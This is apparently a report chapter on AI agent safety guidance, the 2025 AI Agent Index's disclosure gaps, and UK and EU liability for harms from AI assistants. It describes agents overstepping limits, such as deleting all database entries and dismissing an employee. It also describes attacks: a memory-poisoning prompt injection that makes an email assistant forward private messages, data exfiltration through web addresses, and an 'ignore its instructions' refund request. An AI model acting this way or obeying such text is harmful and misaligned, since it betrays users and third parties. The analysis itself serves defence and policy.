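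Microsoft's case study is an attack on an email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker hides a command in an apparently harmless email, and the assistant saves it to memory. Later, during an unrelated task, the assistant retrieves the command and follows it, for example by forwarding private messages to the attacker, even if the user has since deleted the original email. Microsoft suggests that developers require an outside check before an agent can save anything to memory, and limit which parts of the system can read or change that memory.

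Google's guide names two key risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. A rogue action is any behaviour that is unintended, harmful or against policy. An agent might follow an attacker's hidden instructions, send a project update to the wrong person named Mike, or misread the buttons on a website and buy something by accident. The term therefore covers misuse, error and misalignment. Grouping them is useful for containing an agent, since a spending limit works whatever went wrong, but less useful for preventing a repeat, which depends on the cause.

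Data can leak in ways an ordinary user would never notice. An attacker might trick an agent into adding a secret to the end of a web address and then visiting the page. The attacker's server records the full address, including the secret, even if the page is blank.

OpenAI presents guardrails, its word for automatic checks on an agent, as a way to manage risks to data privacy and to a company's reputation. It recommends several types:

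- Classifiers flag irrelevant or unsafe requests, such as a customer telling a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000.
- Filters look for personal information in the agent's replies.
- Fixed rules block forbidden terms or very long messages.
- Risk ratings for each tool determine when the agent must pause.

The sample guardrail code in OpenAI's guide detects customers who are thinking of cancelling a subscription. It is only a programming example, but it protects the company's revenue. A company might use it to pass these customers to a helpful member of staff, or it could use it to make cancelling harder. Gabriel and colleagues had described this type of conflict between a company's interests and its customers' the year before, but the guide does not discuss it.

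### Limits that do not depend on the model

Díaz and colleagues set out three principles for secure agents:

- Agents must have well-defined human controllers. The system should know whose instructions to obey, and should ask for confirmation before critical or irreversible actions.
- Their powers must have limits that suit the task. An agent doing research should not be able to change bank accounts.
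- Their actions, and where possible their planning, must be observable, with secure records of what they read and did.

Google applies these principles through two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model. It inspects each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In Google's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500.

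Under that policy, Operator's $31.43 egg order would have gone through without the user's approval, as would five separate $95 orders totaling $475. Díaz and colleagues say the engine can also take earlier actions into account, so a deployer could limit total spending or require approval for every purchase. They acknowledge that it is difficult to write rules for every situation, and that a rule may block a harmless action or allow a harmful one.

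The second layer uses AI models. Developers train the agent on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, and smaller models check its inputs and outputs for signs of manipulation. These defences handle context better than fixed rules, but new attacks can fool them. Google says neither layer is enough alone.

Díaz and colleagues also say that greater autonomy and power directly increase risk. Three months earlier, Mitchell and colleagues had begun their case against fully autonomous agents with much the same premise. Díaz and colleagues conclude that developers should contain agents, but they do not argue against building any kind of agent. In their abstract for Google's guide, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational", so Google's agents may not all have met it at the time. Díaz and colleagues promise a white paper with more technical detail.

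OpenAI's guide describes optimistic execution, in which the agent starts work while the guardrails run alongside it, and the software halts the run if a check fails. This saves time, but the agent might act before the check has finished. In its later developer documentation, OpenAI advises running the check first if starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

### How much user approval can achieve

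All four documents rely on human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files by default but must ask before changing them. Users can give it lasting permission for routine tasks. OpenAI recommends bringing in a person when an agent keeps failing or is about to take a high-risk action, such as making a payment or issuing a large refund. It says human oversight of high-risk actions should continue "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

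OpenAI does not say how much evidence should justify that confidence. An agent that has issued 300 refunds without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, and assumes that mistakes are independent. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% error rate would mean 100 mistakes, which a team might reasonably accept if the refunds are small.

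Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire for security staff, makes a stronger claim for approval, describing the user's final word as "guaranteeing" that an action matches the user's intent. The Microsoft taxonomy describes two ways approval can fail to do this. An attacker can trigger so many approval requests that a tired user approves the malicious one, or the request may leave out what the user needs to know. In one scenario, the agent asks whether it may send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains.

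Bryan and colleagues recommend giving users enough information to decide, but admit that software designers have long struggled to obtain meaningful consent. Anthropic says that too much detail overwhelms people, and that it tries to strike a balance between too little and too much, which it will need to keep adjusting.

Even well-informed approval protects mainly the person who gives it. In another Microsoft scenario, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee. Asking the manager first would probably have prevented this mistake. But the manager might have approved the dismissal, and the employee would have had no say in it.

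### Agents that work against their users

Anthropic's framework has five principles: keeping humans in control while allowing agents autonomy, making agents' behaviour transparent, aligning agents with human values and expectations, protecting privacy across long interactions, and securing agents' interactions with other systems.

In its framework's discussion of alignment, Anthropic first describes an overeager agent that is asked to organise some files, deletes what it takes to be duplicates and rearranges the rest. Anthropic then says it is more concerned about agents that "actively work against users' interests". It refers to its own tests of extreme scenarios, but the framework gives no figures from them.

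Anthropic clearly acknowledges misalignment but offers no separate remedy for it. It says that reliable measures of an agent's alignment are hard to build, and that transparency and human control will be particularly important until such measures exist. In practice, this means the safeguards it describes for Claude Code, where users can see a list of planned steps, interrupt the agent, and approve changes before it makes them.

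Some of these safeguards would work better than others against an agent with harmful aims. The visible plan helps only if it matches what the agent intends to do, and interruption helps only if the user notices a problem in time. Permissions are more dependable if software outside the model enforces them. An agent that cannot change a file without permission is limited whatever its aims, at least until the user grants lasting permission.

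The Microsoft taxonomy treats misalignment, where an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want, as an effect of other failures. The cause may be flawed data or a deliberate attack. In one scenario, an agent that must keep adding entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the existing entries to make room. Google mentions misalignment as a cause of rogue actions, mostly in the sense of misunderstanding the user. It adds that its outer defences should still work if the agent's reasoning becomes misaligned. OpenAI's guide does not discuss misalignment.

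### Responsibility becomes a matter of records

Bryan and colleagues include insufficient accountability among the 27 failures they list. In their scenario, a company uses agents to help decide employees' annual rewards, and some employees sue for discrimination. The company cannot explain the decisions in court because it kept no record of how the agents reached them. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identity and logging its actions. Díaz and colleagues also call for agent identities and logs, and say that assigning each agent human controllers is essential for accountability.

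Such records are necessary but don't settle who should be held responsible for a harm. Even if a perfect log showed that the agents had consistently scored part-time staff lower, the employer and the model's developer could still blame each other. To address this problem, OpenAI's 2023 white paper proposed that society agree beforehand on each party's duties, but none of the 2025 guides develops that idea.

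Google's principle could push blame towards the wrong person. The "controller" is whoever instructs the agent, and a record of approval will show that they agreed to the action. If the approval request was misleading, the user could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Google also disclaims liability for losses from using its questionnaire, which is normal for free general advice and does not determine who is liable for Google's own agents.

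OpenAI's guide encourages companies to check whether simpler software would be enough before building an agent, and to start with a single agent. This advice is sensible, and it also limits how widely responsibility is spread. But when the guide explains how one agent can hand a customer over completely to another, it discusses efficiency and ease of maintenance, not who is responsible if the second agent does harm.

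### The documents compared

The next table uses the scale for judging documents, with its four steps shortened to "none", "mention", "practice" and "evidence". The grades are judgements, and a practice counts even if it is weak.

| Document | Misuse | Error | Misalignment | Harm to third parties | Responsibility among parties | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
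| OpenAI white paper, 2023 | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | User, company and society: practice | Mention |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | Mention | User, company and society: practice | Practice |
| Bryan and colleagues (Microsoft), 2025 | Evidence | Practice | Practice | Practice | Practice | User and company: practice; society: mention | Mention |
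| OpenAI guide, 2025 | Practice | Practice | None | None | None | User and company: practice; society: none | None |
| Díaz and colleagues (Google), 2025 | Practice | Practice | Practice | Mention | Practice | User and company: practice; society: none | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Practice | Practice | Practice | Mention | None | User and company: practice; society: none | None |

Microsoft's grade of "evidence" for misuse is based on the attack in its case study, which demonstrates a danger but not how reliably the recommended defences stop it. Its "mention" of society refers to people losing knowledge and skills as they rely on agents. The only risk of concentrated power it mentions is that a customer becomes locked in to one supplier. The practice Gabriel and colleagues suggest for concentrated power is to involve the public in choosing the principles that guide assistants. They say developers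 should take some responsibility when they betray users' trust, but do not work out how to divide it. OpenAI's filter for personal information could protect outsiders, but its guide never discusses outsiders.

The 2025 guides cover fewer kinds of risk than OpenAI's 2023 white paper. Coverage of responsibility and effects on society shrank the most, and the guides barely mention races to adopt agents, job losses or many agents failing together. Microsoft's guide is closest to the white paper in the range of risks it covers, and OpenAI's is furthest from it.

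The guides are better on hijacking, which the white paper had left out of its practices. By 2025, Google had described spending rules, attack training and monitoring in enough detail for an engineer to begin building them, and Microsoft had shown how an attack on an agent's memory works. In June 2026, Microsoft added seven failure modes to its list in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Anthropic, which had promised to update its framework, published further guidance in April 2026.

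### Whether the guides are narrow for a good reason

A company can reply that guides for engineers have to be short and usable (Google's is 17 pages), and that it covers severe risks in other documents. OpenAI, for example, had its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published Shah and colleagues' long paper on misuse and misalignment in very capable systems the month before Google's guide appeared, and its earlier ethics paper had covered effects on society.

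A team building a refund agent cannot decide whether a more powerful model is safe to train or release. Catastrophic loss of control therefore belongs in documents about the developer's own decisions, which is a good answer to the complaint that the guides neglect it. The guides also say little about concentrated power because a product team could do little to reduce it.

The reply is weaker on responsibility. A deployer needs to know what it must do, what it can expect from the model's developer, and what happens if both do their part and the agent still harms someone. Most such harms, like a wrong refund or an unfair dismissal, are too small for a document on catastrophic risk such as the Preparedness Framework, and the guide does not refer readers to that document. OpenAI had explained the problem clearly in its 2023 white paper. It could have summarised the problem in a page of the later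 guide or referred readers to the white paper, but it did neither.

An engineer's guide should also cover harm to third parties. A product team can make an agent identify itself to strangers, give the people it affects a way to complain, and test whether it treats them fairly. Microsoft's guide already covers some of this in its scenarios about undisclosed agents and biased scheduling.

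## What agent developers had disclosed by the end of 2025

By August 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published principles or practices for agents, but these documents did not provide evidence that a particular product followed them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It is the most direct measure of the gap between developers' stated principles and their published evidence.

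Leon Staufer, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the project. The Index came out in February 2026, and a revised version followed in June at the FAccT conference, where Chan and colleagues had presented their paper on agentic systems in 2023.

### How the Index works

The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them against three criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, cope with vague instructions and be able to change things in the outside world. It also had to be significant, for example by attracting at least 10,000 online searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills. This last criterion excluded specialised products, such as agents for legal analysis, and agents that AI companies run only internally, which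 Staufer and colleagues consider much more opaque.

The Index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from its price to whether a user can stop it. Eight of the 45 concern safety. Seven authors filled in the fields, each answering certain questions for all the agents, and a second person checked every answer. They read public documents and tried some products, but did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist.

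### Where the gaps are

The number of empty fields in the AI Agent Index depends on the version. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 of 1,350. The June version and the index's website give 227.

Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) are empty, compared with 92 (about 8%) of the other 1,110 fields. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other fields include items that every product has, such as a name and a website.

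A chart by Staufer and colleagues breaks down the safety gaps:

| Safety field | Agents with no information found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents | 22 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Kinds of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Sandboxing | 17 |
| Performance benchmarks | 15 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Rewards or channels for reporting flaws | 8 |

These figures add up to 133, two fewer than the paper's total. An empty field for incidents may mean that the agent has never had one. Without that row, 111 of 210 fields are empty, still more than half.

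According to the paper's headline figures, 25 agents have no published internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing. These counts are slightly higher than the chart's, possibly because some fields contain a comment but no result.

Staufer and colleagues found system cards for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card reports how a developer tested a system and what its limits are. The count of four may be too high. Elsewhere, the paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two agents with a dedicated card, and its entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for Opus 4.5, the model Claude Code runs on.

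The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists the same four as the only agents with agentic safety evaluations among the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy. The other nine had none, and neither did any of the remaining 17 agents, so the gap is not limited to highly autonomous products.

### Autonomy in chat, browser and enterprise agents

The Index takes its five levels, which are based on the user's role, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical agent that books train tickets.

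| Level | The user's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | Asks for train times, then books a ticket |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Chooses a train while the agent fills in the form |
| 3 | Consultant, who advises while the agent takes the lead | Tells the agent whether price or speed matters more |
| 4 | Approver, who steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle | Confirms the payment |
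| 5 | Observer, who has no part in the work | Receives a ticket |

Most products span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from 2 to 4, and its users may not realise that a request typed into a familiar chat window will lead to action on a website. The three types of agent differ in their usual range:

| Type | Agents | Usual level | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | 44% |
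| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1–2 during set-up, 3–5 in use | 66% |

In February, the University of Cambridge reported that browser agents were the least documented, with 64% of fields missing, compared with 63% for enterprise agents. The revised figures reverse that order. The order means little, because there are only five browser agents and a single field changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points. Developers have clearly published less about both types than about chat agents.

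Enterprise agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody present. An employee may have approved the agent's design months earlier without seeing any of the actions it now takes. Breeze, an agent platform from the business software company HubSpot, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it.

Users may still be able to stop an agent with a high autonomy level. The AI Agent Index places Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, at level 4 or 5. According to the Index's *Comet* entry, the researchers could not decide between the two because they never saw Comet ask for approval. Users can watch its actions and stop it at any time, according to the same entry, but they have little chance to steer it.

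Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously have none, including IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. The AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* entry reports that there "doesn't seem to be an option" to stop the agent once it is running. IBM's *Now GA* announces monitoring for live agents on the platform, which should help a company notice a problem but would not stop it. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. OpenAI's white paper had called for a reliable off switch two years earlier.

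### Shared models and unidentified agents

Outside China, almost all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This creates the conditions for the correlated failures that the white paper described, but it also lets evaluators concentrate on a few models. Nine of the 13 enterprise agents let customers choose between providers, which would help if one provider had an outage, but less if the models shared a weakness.

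For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this to their customers, who may have little reason to do it.

Websites can also have difficulty recognising agents. Six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and the company Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots. For seven agents, the developers publish technical details that let a website recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from. This resembles the traceability that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023, and it shows that at least one company could provide it.

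Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Perplexity argues that its assistants need not obey it because they work "just like a human assistant" for the user. This argument is reasonable when the agent only reads a page the user could open, but weaker when the agent buys something, because the shop then has its own interest in knowing whether the buyer is a person or an agent. Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and has sued the company.

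### How responsibility is split

Several companies can contribute to one agent, as they do with HubSpot's Breeze. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the templates and tools, and the customer writes the instructions and chooses what triggers the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. If a Breeze agent sent confidential prices to the wrong client, OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer would each have only part of the evidence about why. This is the "accountability horizon" that Cobbe and colleagues had described.

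Staufer and colleagues warn that tests of the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which the model's developer may never see. They conclude that no single company bears clear responsibility, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that responsibility is unclear from public documents. They did not compare the companies' contracts or follow a dispute through the courts, and a contract or ruling might assign responsibility more clearly.

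### The charge of safety washing

Staufer and colleagues say their findings suggest "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but disclose the supporting evidence selectively. Developers refer to such a framework for 15 of the 30 agents but have published internal safety results for only five, so at least ten agents have a framework but no published results.

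Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model, which is a fair description for those agents. This is the most misleading practice the Index identifies, because a buyer could easily assume that a model's test results also cover the agent built on it.

The charge of safety washing doesn't fit every developer. Ten agents have no safety framework, so their developers cannot be using one to look responsible. Staufer and colleagues also rely on the contrast between what developers publish about capability and about safety, but only nine agents have published capability benchmarks, compared with five that have published safety results. Most developers published neither. Safety washing also usually implies an attempt to mislead, and the Index has no evidence about companies' motives.

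The companies compared in the previous section did relatively well on safety disclosure. Staufer and colleagues found the most extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

But the large companies disclosed more about some products than others. Microsoft had published its taxonomy of agent failures, yet its Copilot Studio was not among the four agents with a system card. Neither was OpenAI's AgentKit, a tool for building agents. AgentKit offered optional guardrails, but OpenAI had disclosed little about built-in ones. OpenAI's practical guide had also left most safety tasks to the team building the agent. On the scale for judging documents, these companies had attached practices to many risks but had published evidence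 for only some of their products.

### What missing information can prove

A company may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives no methods or results. The Index therefore cannot show how many agents went untested. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), Staufer believes that evaluation suited to an agent's actual use is "not currently done outside of the very big AI companies". This is an informed opinion, but public documents are not enough to confirm it.

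Full disclosure doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. The entry for Claude Code, the best-documented agent, lists a cyber-espionage campaign under known incidents. The researchers also read only English and Mandarin documents, so they may have missed some in other languages.

According to the Index, developers had published no safety results for 25 of these 30 agents by the end of 2025. A hospital or bank choosing among the agents therefore could not have compared their safety results. The missing results would also hinder an insurer, or a court asking whether a company had met the usual standard of testing.

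### Developers' responses and later disclosure

Staufer and colleagues sent companies their draft entries on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January to correct mistakes. About 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The holidays fell during this period, which may partly explain the low response rate. The previous edition had a higher response rate, which the researchers attribute to the academic groups it included.

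Since February, the number of empty fields in the Index has risen, and the number of agents with known incidents or security concerns has gone from five to eight. The researchers, though careful, had evidently found it hard to get a complete picture the first time.

Disclosure is more established for models than for agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers commonly publish pre-release test results in a model card or system card, and that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, require some information sharing about the risks of general-purpose AI. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model can benefit from that disclosure without disclosing anything itself.

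In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing. It praises Anthropic for evaluating whether its models scheme and for publishing their system prompts, but urges the company to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause development. The institute assesses whole companies, so its findings do not show whether the gaps for particular agents have closed.

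Businesses that use agents want more information too. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners ask for "Agent Cards" that would list an agent's developer, owner, abilities, level of autonomy and risk assessment. They mainly want the cards to help their own executives and security staff keep track of agents, though, and a card that stays inside a company would not help the people its agents deal with.

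## December 2025 to 2026: who answers when a delegated task causes harm

A company choosing an agent can ask the developer for test results, but a person harmed by the agent may have to work out what went wrong from the outside and prove it in court. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank that studies AI and data, examined whether such people could get compensation in *The Regulation of Delegation*. The report, published on 1 December 2025 with legal analysis by the firm AWO, found that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, as MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reported.

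### Four assistants and the laws that might apply

The institute's report is about "Advanced AI Assistants". *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary of the report by the law firm Wiggin, describes these as apps built on large general-purpose models that converse fluently, adapt to each user and take on a human-like role. Gabriel and colleagues had used almost the same term for systems that plan and carry out actions. The institute's definition is wider because it includes chatbots that only talk.

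Julia Smakman, a senior researcher at the institute, describes the report's four scenarios in a Tech Policy Press article, *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (2025). The right-hand column below matches each scenario with one of the legal obstacles she discusses.

| Assistant | Harm | An obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse | Psychological harm, dependence, social withdrawal | Medical-device rules apply only to products intended for a medical purpose |
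| A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are bad for the user | Financial loss, less control over spending | The legal status of an assistant's "decision" is unclear |
| A legal advice assistant gives wrong advice on a housing or benefits claim | Lost income or benefits | Failing to stop a model from inventing law may not count as carelessness |
| A companion gradually draws a user towards intolerant political views | Manipulated opinions | The law has no clear remedy for a changed opinion |

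Only the personal assistant is clearly an agent. The others mostly give advice, so the report is partly about chatbots.

The analysis tests the scenarios against data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, and against rules for particular sectors such as financial services and the legal profession. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how an assistant behaved in one case. Sector rules are stronger, but they do not apply at all to a product just outside their scope, as a "wellbeing" app probably would be. Human rights law mainly binds public bodies, and most assistants come from private companies. Consumer and contract law apply more widely, but a claimant still needs evidence.

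The scenarios are hypothetical, and the institute chose them because the users were vulnerable or the effects on society could be large. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people go without compensation, but they are a reasonable way to look for gaps in the law before many cases reach court.

### From a bad broadband contract to a failed claim

The personal assistant example shows how a claim can fail at several points. Suppose the assistant has permission to manage a user's household bills, and moves the user from a broadband contract at £30 a month to a two-year contract at £42 a month. The new provider pays the assistant's maker for each customer the assistant brings in. The switch costs the user an extra £288 over the two years. These details are hypothetical, but Smakman describes most of the obstacles.

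The user first needs a law that applies. The UK has no statute specifically on AI assistants, and rules on financial advice do not cover broadband. That leaves contract, negligence and consumer law.

The user then needs evidence of what went wrong. The assistant may have favoured the provider that paid its maker, misread the price, or misunderstood an instruction to find a faster connection. A data protection request would not reveal which happened.

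Next, the user would usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, but nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a shopping agent. In negligence claims, English courts also rarely award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken responsibility for protecting the claimant from it.

The company can also point to the user's own conduct. British consumers can usually cancel a contract made online within 14 days, but this user had stopped checking what the assistant did. Companies design assistants to win this kind of trust, but Smakman warns that relying too much on an assistant can weaken a claim, because the law may expect people to have taken opportunities to limit their losses.

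Few people would go through all this for £288, so the claim would probably end there, without a court deciding whether the company had behaved properly. The claim would have much better prospects if the user could prove that the hidden payment caused the switch.

### Three problems of responsibility

People often use "accountability gap" for three different problems. The table separates them by changing the facts of the broadband case.

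| Problem | What happens in the broadband case | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell which party caused the harm | The assistant's maker blames the model, and the model's developer blames a comparison site's prices | Records that the companies must disclose, or a rule that makes them jointly liable |
| The law gives the victim no claim | The records are complete, but no law required the assistant to look for a better deal | A new duty, with a right to compensation |
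| The blame falls on the user who clicked "approve" | The user approved the switch from a summary that left out the higher price | Rules on what an approval request must disclose, and on how far approval excuses a company |

Fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. Detailed logs would show what the assistant did but would not make its conduct unlawful. They would also record the user's click, which could help turn the user into a moral crumple zone. A new right to compensation would do little for someone who could not find out which company to sue.

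None of the three is quite the responsibility gap that Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame because nobody could foresee what the machine would do. In the broadband case, the assistant's maker accepted payments that conflicted with its customer's interests, so it may well deserve blame even if it never has to pay for the harm.

### Regulators say firms remain responsible

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, reached a more optimistic conclusion three months after the institute. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) includes a case study of an agent much like the institute's personal assistant. The agent monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases within limits the user has set.

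The authority similarly warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", because its maker can profit by steering people towards products that suit them less well. The agent may search only part of the market without telling the user, or switch them to the wrong deal. People who delegate for a long time may also become worse at noticing mistakes.

The CMA holds that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision. In its view, an agent that misleads or pressures consumers into acting against their economic interests is likely to break that law. In its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), it writes that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". According to Ashurst's *Free agent*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The CMA opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation",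 which it thinks could hold back innovation and growth.

This addresses part of the problem. A business that deals with consumers cannot blame its software, and a regulator can investigate a pattern of hidden commissions that no single customer could see. However, a fine does not by itself repay the person who lost £288, and the authority has to choose which cases to pursue. The rule also gives a small firm little guidance on how to recover its losses from the developer of the model it used.

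The CMA's own case study suggests that the law is less settled than its guidance implies. Its list of safeguards includes clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions", which would hardly be needed if liability were already clear. That safeguard would not cover the broadband switch, because the user had authorised the assistant to change providers and the harm came from how it used that permission.

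The authority also considers the risk that businesses' pricing agents may learn to react to one another in ways that weaken competition, even if the businesses never communicate. This harm would be almost impossible for one customer to identify, because each would see only a slightly higher price, as tenants did with rent-setting software.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its own report in January 2026. The ICO agrees with the CMA that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems, but acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which organisation is responsible for what.

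Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the maker of the broadband assistant tells a cloud company to store users' bills, the maker is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. The roles are less clear if the assistant decides for itself to fetch bank statements through a third company's tool. The ICO treats this uncertainty as a new risk of agentic AI. It also warns that companies may define an agent's purpose so broadly that almost any use of data seems to fit.

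This puts the ICO closer than the CMA to the institute's position, though the ICO proposes less. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report is neither guidance nor a statement of what it formally expects from companies. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* says the section on accountability takes up only half a page.

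### Data and the user's ability to leave

Smakman raised questions about data and control before the institute's legal analysis began. In *AI assistants* (2024), she pointed out that privacy policies may not make clear what a company will do with a user's data or how long it will keep them. An assistant that knows its user well can also be hard to give up, because a replacement would have to learn everything again. In her 2025 article, she added that assistants may become gatekeepers that decide which information and products people see.

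The CMA is also concerned that users may find it hard to leave an agent. It wants them to be able to move their data, preferences and an agent's "memory" to a competitor, and wants agents to work across different companies' services. But an agent with up-to-date access to someone's bank, energy supplier and shopping accounts holds the concentration of personal information that the ICO lists as a risk. Making it easier to switch agents gives users more power over companies, but it could also increase the damage if one agent leaks their information or uses it to manipulate them.

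The two regulators work with those for financial services and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In April 2026, the forum reported from discussions with firms that authority and intent can "blur over time" as an agent keeps working. One suggestion was to let permission expire when a task is complete, so that an agent asked to find a mortgage would stop once the user had one. Under that rule, permission for one switch in the broadband case would not have allowed the assistant to make another a year later.

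MLex summarised the same post more bluntly in its headline, *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Even so, all four regulators think existing law applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. They explained how it applies to personal agents in a joint statement of 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). On 16 November they wrote to ministers to set out what they expect from firms that sell these agents.

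### A panel of lawyers disagrees with the institute

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on who is liable for harm that AI causes unintentionally. It concluded nearly the opposite of what the institute had. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks victims have remedies even without an AI-specific law, through established areas such as contract, negligence and product liability. The Taskforce still used the institute's framework to identify the parties involved in an AI system, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

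In the Taskforce's view, developers' liability depends heavily on what they could foresee. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. But according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

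Liability therefore depends largely on how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. English negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. If a developer had to predict the exact sequence of steps, it could use its agent's unpredictability as an excuse. Operator's egg purchase was foreseeable under the English test, since OpenAI had a rule against unconfirmed purchases.

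Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement also expands on two doctrines that could help when many parties are involved. Under the first, a claimant can sometimes succeed by showing that a defendant's fault materially contributed to the damage, even if it was not the only cause. Under the second, some organisations owe duties of care that they cannot pass to anyone else. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the example of a hospital trust, which could not escape liability by blaming the developer of its AI tool.

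The user's carelessness can still reduce the compensation. If a court found that the broadband customer had a good negligence claim but was 25% responsible for the loss, it would award £216 instead of £288. This is fairer than rejecting the claim outright, but the court must still decide how closely a person should monitor an assistant that is sold as reducing the need to do so.

The two reports conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Taskforce asked whether English law has principles a court could apply, while the institute asked whether people would have an effective route to compensation. The Taskforce also left out data protection, AI used by public authorities, and the legal issues that arise when AI forms contracts, so its statement does not settle whether the broadband contract binds the user or whether the assistant's maker misused the user's data.

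"No meaningful protection" is too strong a description for a patient injured in hospital, who has an obvious defendant with a duty of care. The institute has the better argument on small financial losses and changes of opinion, where the evidence is hard to get or the harm has no established remedy. Mills & Reeve point out that the Taskforce's statement may influence judges but does not bind them, so its optimistic view has yet to be tested in many disputes.

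### What California and the European Union have changed

California bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. But the rule does not specify which company should pay, and a defendant could still argue that the user approved the action.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, imposing strict liability for products released after 9 December 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the two and presents the directive as an example of a different regulatory philosophy from the Taskforce's statement. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

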